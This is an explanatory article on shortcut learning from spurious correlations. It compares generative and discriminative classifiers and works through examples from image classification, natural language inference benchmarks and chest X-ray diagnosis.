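# Shortcut learning from spurious correlations, and whether generative classifiers avoid it

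## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and two ways to build a classifier

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cow", to a picture. It learns from a training set of pictures that people have already labelled. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how such classifiers miss a cow on a beach and may label a green hillside with no animal on it as a "herd of grazing sheep".

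Researchers call the grass rule a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue no longer accompanies the label. Shortcut learning is when a model learns such a rule in training. It happens well beyond pictures of animals. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men and could still infer an applicant's gender from the names of women's colleges after the applicant's name was removed.

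Most of the classifiers in these examples are discriminative, meaning they learn only to separate the labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers, an older type, rely on shortcuts less because they learn what the inputs of each class look like. Studies from 2026 on text and on image backgrounds found the opposite.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

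The standard way to catch a classifier that merely memorizes is to split the labelled data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A classifier that has overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of individual training examples, does badly on the held-out part. But a classifier that uses a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass they stand on, passes the test because the cows in the held-out pictures stand on grass too.

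Geirhos and colleagues showed the difference with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, as it would have with any of the three rules. When the researchers placed the objects elsewhere in the image, accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing because the network had learned to classify by position.

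They order decision rules by the tests each one passes. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training data. Overfitted rules do, but they fail on held-out in-distribution examples, which come from the same source as the training data. Shortcuts pass that test and fail only on out-of-distribution examples, which come from a changed source. The rule that people intended passes both tests. In the star-and-moon example, people expected the network to classify by shape, but it had no way to infer this from the training pictures.

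The choice of network also matters. The experiment used a fully connected network, so each unit could respond to particular places in the image. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it could not have learned the position shortcut. Such tendencies to learn one solution over others that fit the data equally well make up a model's inductive bias.

### What makes a correlation spurious

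Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its behaviour on tests. Later surveys keep that idea and also describe how shortcuts arise from the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, defines spurious correlations relative to a task. Whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant to it. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

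The survey's running example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's body is a core feature because it determines the label by the definition of the task. The background is a spurious feature because a duck in a field is still a waterbird. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat instead, the background would be the core feature and the bird's body would be spurious. On this view, even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The background would still not determine whether a bird is a waterbird even if every waterbird in the dataset were photographed on water.

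The Darmstadt group also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations, which call for different remedies. Some correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so the correlation will also appear in a larger or more careful sample. Others arise from sampling. If one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures, the signature would predict the label only in that collection.

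Definitions of spurious correlation differ. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that appeared in a journal in 2026, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. It defines a spurious correlation as a pairing of a label with an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. This definition is hard to take literally, since grass predicts cows rather well in the training set. It works only if "non-predictive" means that the attribute does not determine the label once the surroundings change.

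*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, uses a statistical condition instead. An attribute *a* and a label *y* are spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Webbed feet also meet this condition, so someone still has to decide which attributes are incidental. The paper also distinguishes the correlations present in a dataset from the subset that a trained model exploits, which is more useful for what follows.

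Finding a cue in the data is much easier than showing that a model depends on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which still uses the 2020 definition of shortcut learning, audits a fake-news corpus for such cues. One of its probes is a classifier given only an article's metadata. If this classifier scores well, the benchmark is suspect, but the score cannot show what a model that reads the full article has learned.

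### Counting by group

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pictures, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 90% of each half.

| | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbird | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Landbird | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each combination of label and background is a group. The two groups where the background agrees with the label have 450 examples each and are called the majority groups. The two where it conflicts with the label have 50 each and are called the minority groups.

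A rule based only on the background labels a picture "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if it is land. It gets 900 of the 1,000 pictures right, so its average accuracy is 90%. It scores 100% on both majority groups and 0% on both minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups, is 0%. A second rule, based only on the bird's body, gets 85% right in every group, so its average and worst-group accuracy are both 85%. Anyone choosing between the two rules by average accuracy would choose the background shortcut.

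Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), makes much the same choice. It adjusts the model to lower the average loss on the training set, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, a group is a pair g = (y, a) of label and spurious attribute. ERM weights each group's average loss by the group's size, so in the example the minority groups carry a tenth of the weight. The worst-group loss is the highest average loss of any group, whatever its size.

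The problem is worse because networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and a stretch of blue water is simpler than the shape of a bill. Li and colleagues describe how, in discriminative classifiers, the loss on the majority examples flattens out once the background lets the model fit them confidently, and then does little to push the model towards the core feature. A large network can memorize the remaining, conflicting examples and reach a near-perfect training score while learning little about birds.

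Worst-group accuracy has limits as a measure. Someone must know the spurious feature and record it for every test picture. The measure is also noisy for small groups, since one picture in a group of 50 changes the accuracy by two percentage points. And a group can score badly for other reasons, such as blurred pictures, so a low score makes a shortcut likely but doesn't prove one.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

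The background rule's accuracy on any new collection equals the share of pictures in which the background matches the bird. That is 90% in the table, 50% where backgrounds are evenly mixed and 10% where the proportions are reversed. When the groups stay the same and only their proportions change, the change is called a subpopulation shift. Li and colleagues give the example of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to classify whether a person's hair is blond. It contains very few blond men, so models typically learn to use gender as a cue.

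In a domain shift, the source of the data changes. Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, has training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. Hospitals stain slides and collect samples differently, and traces of these differences that helped a model classify images from the first three hospitals may mislead it at the fourth. FMoW, a collection of satellite images, combines both kinds of shift by testing models on images from a later period and comparing their performance across regions of the world.

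These shifts support different conclusions. In CelebA the suspected cue is gender, so researchers can test for it by comparing results on blond men and blond women. At a new hospital many things change at once, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model depended on something local but doesn't show what. The drop may not come from a shortcut at all, since the new slides could be harder to read.

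### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Much of the work on avoiding shortcuts rebalances the training data so that a spurious cue no longer predicts the label, which usually requires knowing what the cue is. Generative classification instead changes what the model learns from the same data.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the two approaches. A discriminative classifier learns which features of an input *x* best separate the possible labels *y*. In its probabilistic form, it models p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and returns the class most likely to have produced the input. An earlier draft (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) illustrates the difference with cats and dogs. If every dog in the training set wears a collar and no cat does,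 a discriminative model can separate them by the collar and learn nothing else about either animal. A generative model has to represent what dogs look like, and one could ask it to draw a dog.

To get from p(x|y) to a label, a generative classifier uses Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, the probability of the label before anyone looks at the picture, and p(x|y) is the likelihood of the picture under that label. The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so the classifier can ignore it and pick the label with the largest p(x|y) × p(y).

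Take a picture from a minority group, a waterbird standing on land, and reduce it to two observations: the body looks like a waterbird's, and the background is land. By the table, 10% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds have a land background. Suppose further that 95% of waterbirds, and 5% of landbirds, have a body that looks like a waterbird's. If the two observations are independent within each class, their probabilities multiply:

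- waterbird: 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0475
- landbird: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.0225

The last factor in each line is the prior. Dividing 0.0475 by the sum of the two products gives p(waterbird|x) = 0.68. The classifier correctly predicts "waterbird", although the background favored the other class.

A discriminative classifier for the same picture is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total *z* into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each feature is +1 when it points to a waterbird and −1 when it points to a landbird. With a weight of 2.94 on the body and 2.20 on the background, the total is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74, which converts to 0.68. This matches the generative classifier's result because the weights are the logarithms of 0.95/0.05 and 0.90/0.10. This is why Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, treat the two methods as a pair.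 Both belong to the same family of models, but they differ in the quantity that training optimizes.

A deep network trained on raw pixels may not reach those weights. Suppose training stops with a weight of only 0.5 on the body, because bodies are harder to make out, and 2.2 on the background. The total becomes 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7, and the probability of "waterbird" falls to 0.15. Because the background now always outweighs the body, this classifier makes the same predictions as the background rule and still gets 90% of the training pictures right.

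The generative calculation above is naive Bayes, which is "naive" because it assumes that features are independent within each class. It has been used to classify text since the 1960s. In text classification, the features are words, and the likelihoods come from counting how often each word occurs in the documents of a class. In the textbook's worked example, a classifier trained on five one-line film reviews labels "predictable with no fun" as negative, with a score nearly twice that of the positive class. Linear discriminant analysis, which dates back to Ronald Fisher's work of 1936, models each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, with the same spread for every class but a different centre for each.

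Both methods went out of fashion. Ng and Jordan quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly, without first solving the more general problem of modelling p(x|y), and they report that most of the field agreed. But they found that although logistic regression does at least as well given unlimited data, naive Bayes can reach its own limiting accuracy with far fewer examples. That comparison assumes test data drawn like the training data, so it doesn't show whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Another obstacle was that for a long time nobody had good models of p(x|y) for data as complicated as photographs. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and large language models have changed that, and researchers now use both as classifiers.

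A generative model might learn more than the shortcut because it has to model the whole input, the bird as well as the water. But the shortcut is part of that input, so an accurate model of waterbird pictures may still be a problem, since it also captures the fact that waterbirds are usually on water.

Li and colleagues partly answer this worry. A model that has learned both features need not weigh them equally, and they expect it to favour the one that agrees with the label more consistently. The bird example fits this expectation, but it also shows that a generative classifier can still take the shortcut. If the body cue is right 80% of the time instead of 95%, the products for the same picture become 0.04 for waterbird and 0.09 for landbird, so the classifier chooses landbird. Given the frequencies in the training set, landbird is even the best guess. Geirhos and colleagues cautioned in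 2020 that learning to generate the data forces a network to model every variation in them, but does not by itself make it work out of distribution.

Naive Bayes has a further weakness because it counts correlated features as separate evidence. If the background enters the earlier example twice, once as colour and once as texture, the land background contributes 0.10 × 0.10 for waterbirds and 0.90 × 0.90 for landbirds. With a body cue that is right 95% of the time, the probability of "waterbird" then drops from 0.68 to 0.19. Logistic regression would split one weight between the two copies. Modern generative models do not assume independence, so they need not make this mistake, but in many photographs the background still fills more of the frame than the bird.

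## Natural language inference: hiding the premise and contradicting the cue

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

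NLI became a standard test of language understanding because choosing the right label seems to require comparing the two sentences. Researchers have checked whether it does by hiding the premise and counting how many labels a classifier still gets right, or by writing new pairs in which a suspected cue points to the wrong label.

### Hiding the premise

SNLI, the first large English dataset for the task, appeared in 2015 and has about 570,000 pairs. Its creators took premises from photo captions, showed them to crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) and asked the workers to write one hypothesis per label. MultiNLI (MNLI) used the same method with text from more genres.

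Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that this method left annotation artefacts, which are patterns that come from how people wrote the examples rather than from the task. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test set right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test pairs from the training genres and 52.3% on pairs from other genres, compared with about 35% for guessing.

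To find the words that gave labels away, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is high when a word and a label occur together more often than by chance. Entailed hypotheses had generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", because workers replaced the dog, guitar or beach in the caption with a broader term. Neutral hypotheses added details, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" or a clause beginning with "because". Contradictions had "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many captions describe dogs.

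The example about the two dogs comes from the instructions that SNLI's workers received. Its entailed hypothesis replaces dogs with animals and a field with the outdoors, and its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers to write their own hypotheses in the same way.

The length of a hypothesis was also a cue to its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

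### What a hypothesis-only score can show

The fastText result proves that the cues exist. To test whether models that receive both sentences use them, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into Easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard ones, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that these models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but Hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, and 72.7% is still about twice the score expected from guessing.

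Deleting the Easy pairs from the training data might not help. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue for those labels.

A classifier trained on hypotheses alone can learn only the cues in them, while one trained on full pairs can also learn to compare the sentences. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models trained on full pairs make this comparison or rely on the cues. A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of each example, such as the hypothesis. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SNLI with and without the premises. It scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

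They then chose 300 pairs that a simpler model, either the hypothesis-only one or one that ignores most word order, had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but left the hypothesis the same. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new premise puts her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get nearly all the edited pairs wrong.

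The full RoBERTa model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for neutral to entailment. So RoBERTa uses the premise, though not reliably enough to rule out some dependence on the cues. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later ran similar tests on more tasks and datasets and found that full models may still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

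### Contradicting the cue

The most direct way to test for a shortcut is to build examples on which it fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for the overlap between premise and hypothesis. They suspected that models were using three heuristics, each of which labels a pair "entailment" too readily:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
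- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

These heuristics usually give the right label in MNLI's training set. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic is right and 261 where it is wrong, so it is right 89% of the time, about as often as the background is in the waterbird example. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model could label those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

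McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. The heuristics give the right label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the rest. The team merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so guessing scores 50%. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar could not explain a failure.

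They trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes the words of a sentence in order, and SPINN uses the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, heuristic right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
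| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The contrast between the two halves of HANS is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the low scores alone. A model that had general difficulty with the sentences would make mistakes in both halves, but these models answered "entailment" almost every time. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% accuracy on HANS, but they did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%).

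HANS is less informative about which heuristic a model uses. Every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise, so a model that follows only lexical overlap fails on all three kinds of pair.

BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to training on MNLI, which rarely required the model to use this distinction.

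Experiments that changed the training data supported this explanation. After training on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed. The added pairs also raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs in a separate dataset of short comparative sentences from 28% to 73%. But when the added pairs included passive premises with non-entailed hypotheses and none with entailed hypotheses, BERT got 0% of the omitted kind right. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

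### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Those results are old, but HANS is still in use. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats its non-entailment half as the key measure of reliance on shallow heuristics. *UNMASK* reports recent HANS scores for older models trained on MNLI. BERT got 52.4% right, barely above guessing, and RoBERTa got 74.5%. RoBERTa's gains were uneven. On examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer, it scored 81% for lexical overlap but only 30% for subsequences.

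Comparable figures for large current models are scarce. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, say that attention has moved from NLI to broader benchmarks. They cite earlier work in which two language models with seven and eight billion parameters scored about 67% on MNLI when prompted with a few examples, compared with 84.6% for the much smaller BERT after training on the dataset. Some of BERT's lead may come from the artefacts, which prompted models have less opportunity to learn.

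Larger models do well on at least some NLI data, but high accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't rule out shortcuts. *LOGicalThought* (2025) reports high accuracy for GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 on ContractNLI, a dataset of legal contracts, and suggests that standard NLI benchmarks may no longer challenge such models.

More targeted tests suggest that some models do rely on such cues. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined a bias in how common the words are in each premise-hypothesis pair. Language models made more errors on pairs that went against the bias than on pairs that fitted it, and further training on NLI data strengthened this pattern.

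Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the artefacts either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models wrote new hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers trained on those hypotheses alone reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 67% for fastText on the human-written ones.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, looks much cleaner. Without the premise, the F1 score of Google's Gemma-3-27B fell from 87 to 24, below the 33 expected from random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a label's examples that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label.) But the researchers seem to have prompted an existing model, whereas Gururangan and colleagues trained one on the hypotheses. This is a weaker test, because a model that isn't trained on the dataset can't learn the dataset's own cues.

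High scores on partial inputs are also harder to interpret for models that reason at length before answering. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave 12 such models only the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. In their written reasoning, the models recalled facts, eliminated options and picked the odd one out. Only some of these strategies rely on spurious correlations.

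### Finding cues automatically

McCoy and colleagues could build HANS because they already suspected word overlap. Even hiding the premise requires someone to guess which part of the input holds the cue. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the search for text classifiers. For MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
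2. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. Removing duplicates and broken patterns left 172.
3. The program runs every pattern on the pairs and tests whether it goes with a label. It uses 70% of the pairs to find associations and the other 30% to confirm them, then keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. It looks at pairs that have the cue but a different correct label, which are minority groups in the earlier sense. A classifier that relies on the cue will predict the cue's label too often here. All ten patterns passed this screen.
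5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair from a prompt that omits the expected answer. The cue counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The last step distinguishes cues that the model uses from cues that are only present in the data. Researchers edit medical images for the same purpose. The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

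| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change on BERT (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
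| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row is poor evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof. The test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average drop was about as large as for the negation cue, which passed with 421 pairs. The row above it is better evidence, since RoBERTa's probability barely changed over 78 pairs.

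An edit can leave a cue in place without the program detecting it. One hypothesis says that no temples in Nepal take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style", and its edited version says that temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The program counts the negation cue as removed because "cannot" is missing from its word list, which could make a classifier's reliance on negation look smaller than it is. The program could also overstate reliance on a cue, because GPT-4o removes several cues at once when they occur together, and the program can attribute one cue's effect to another. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and judged that 45 had kept their label.

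In each of two film review datasets, *UNMASK* found ten words or word groups, such as "superb" and "stupid", that were associated with positive or negative labels. It could test 13 of the 20 and confirmed none as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because sentiment words are part of the task. The test's design also made this result likely, since an edit that removes "superb" has to keep the review positive, which leaves other praise for the classifier to use.

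The main cues the method confirmed on MNLI, overlap and negation, were already well known. GPT-4o's training data may well have included them, so finding them is weak evidence that the method can discover new ones. Better evidence comes from RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, where the search found that naming a Harry Potter house correlated with being the preferred answer in one subset. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't check whether any model uses this cue. The method also misses cues that can't be written as simple rules, such as topic or style.

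### Starting from the model's explanations

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, start from the trained model instead of the dataset. They divide each recording into tenth-of-a-second segments, silence different combinations of them and measure how the classifier's output changes. They keep the tenth of the recording that most affects the output, and six audio-language models describe what can be heard in it. Another language model then looks for concepts that recur across 30 recordings of a class and are absent from other classes. A concept is kept if at least three of the six sets of descriptions support it, and a person judges whether it belongs to the task.

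They tested this on shortcuts they had planted. They trained one classifier on applause that always came with laughter and another on applause without it, and likewise paired dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech and liquids with female speech. To see which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, they tested those trained with the extra sound twice, once on target recordings that contained it and once on different target recordings that did not. The recordings of the other classes stayed the same. Without the female speech, the score for liquids, averaged over liquid and non-liquid recordings, fell from 0.85 to 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores for applause, birds and cars also fell significantly, but the score for dogs did not.

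The method named laughter, male speech and speaking, three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, it produced only "continuous sound". One of the six audio models had identified the wind, but the method discarded its answer because three models had to agree. Bolaños and colleagues report a score of four out of five because they also count the dog classifier, for which the method correctly found no clock.

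The classifier trained on applause without laughter also produced an unexpected concept, "beep". Half of the 30 applause recordings had music labels, and music that cuts off abruptly can sound like a beep. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that their method can reveal shortcuts nobody planted, but they didn't test whether this classifier does worse without the music.

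## Chest X-rays: testing at another hospital and editing the image

Chest X-rays contain many cues that correlate with a disease but aren't signs of it. A metal letter in the corner marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differs between hospitals. An image from a portable scanner suggests the patient was too ill to go to the radiology department. A tube in the chest means a doctor has already treated a collapsed lung. Classifiers trained on ordinary hospital archives have learned to use some of these cues.

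### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested the networks on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data (internal tests) and on images from elsewhere (external tests).

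They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). The AUC equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC on Indiana |
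|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's images performed significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own. The drops in performance in Indiana were too small to distinguish from chance, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

In the bottom row, the network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but no more than 0.805 on either hospital's images alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, about 91% of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray itself and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one has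 an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they applied such a rule to the test images.

The network trained on both hospitals also had the largest fall between its internal test and Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815. It still scored highest of the three in Indiana, though the margins of error overlap. A large fall means that the internal score was misleading, but the model can still be the best one available.

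A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly classified 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal side markers helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A network could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of images, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department).

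To test whether the pneumonia networks use this cue, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC on Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
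| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose whenever the hospital was predictive of the disease. Since the sets differed in little else, this is good evidence of a shortcut. The harm in Indiana is less certain, because although the AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.641 in the worst case, the margins of error overlap.

### COVID-19 detectors

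In 2020, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so the source perfectly predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative X-rays from NIH. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

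The team also trained detectors on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region but from separate collections. These detectors also did well on internal tests and badly on external ones. Simpler networks had the same problem. Performance also fell when detectors were tested only on positives in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" did not explain the fall.

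To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the image regions that most affected the prediction. The maps often highlighted the side markers, so they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied the odds for the negative image by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

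The researchers recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The hospital an image came from then no longer perfectly predicts its label, though Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests that the proportion of positive cases also has to be similar across hospitals.

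### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, which is visible in later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe how a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. Patients with drains had already been treated, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

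*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported a similar fall on images without drains in the NIH data and in CheXpert, another large public collection. Relying on drains can also look like sex bias. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a network detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other, but the researchers no longer found a significant difference after they balanced the data by drain.

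Those results are from older networks, but large pretrained image models still have the problem. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 25% of other cases. They tested classifiers on images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the label and on images where it didn't.

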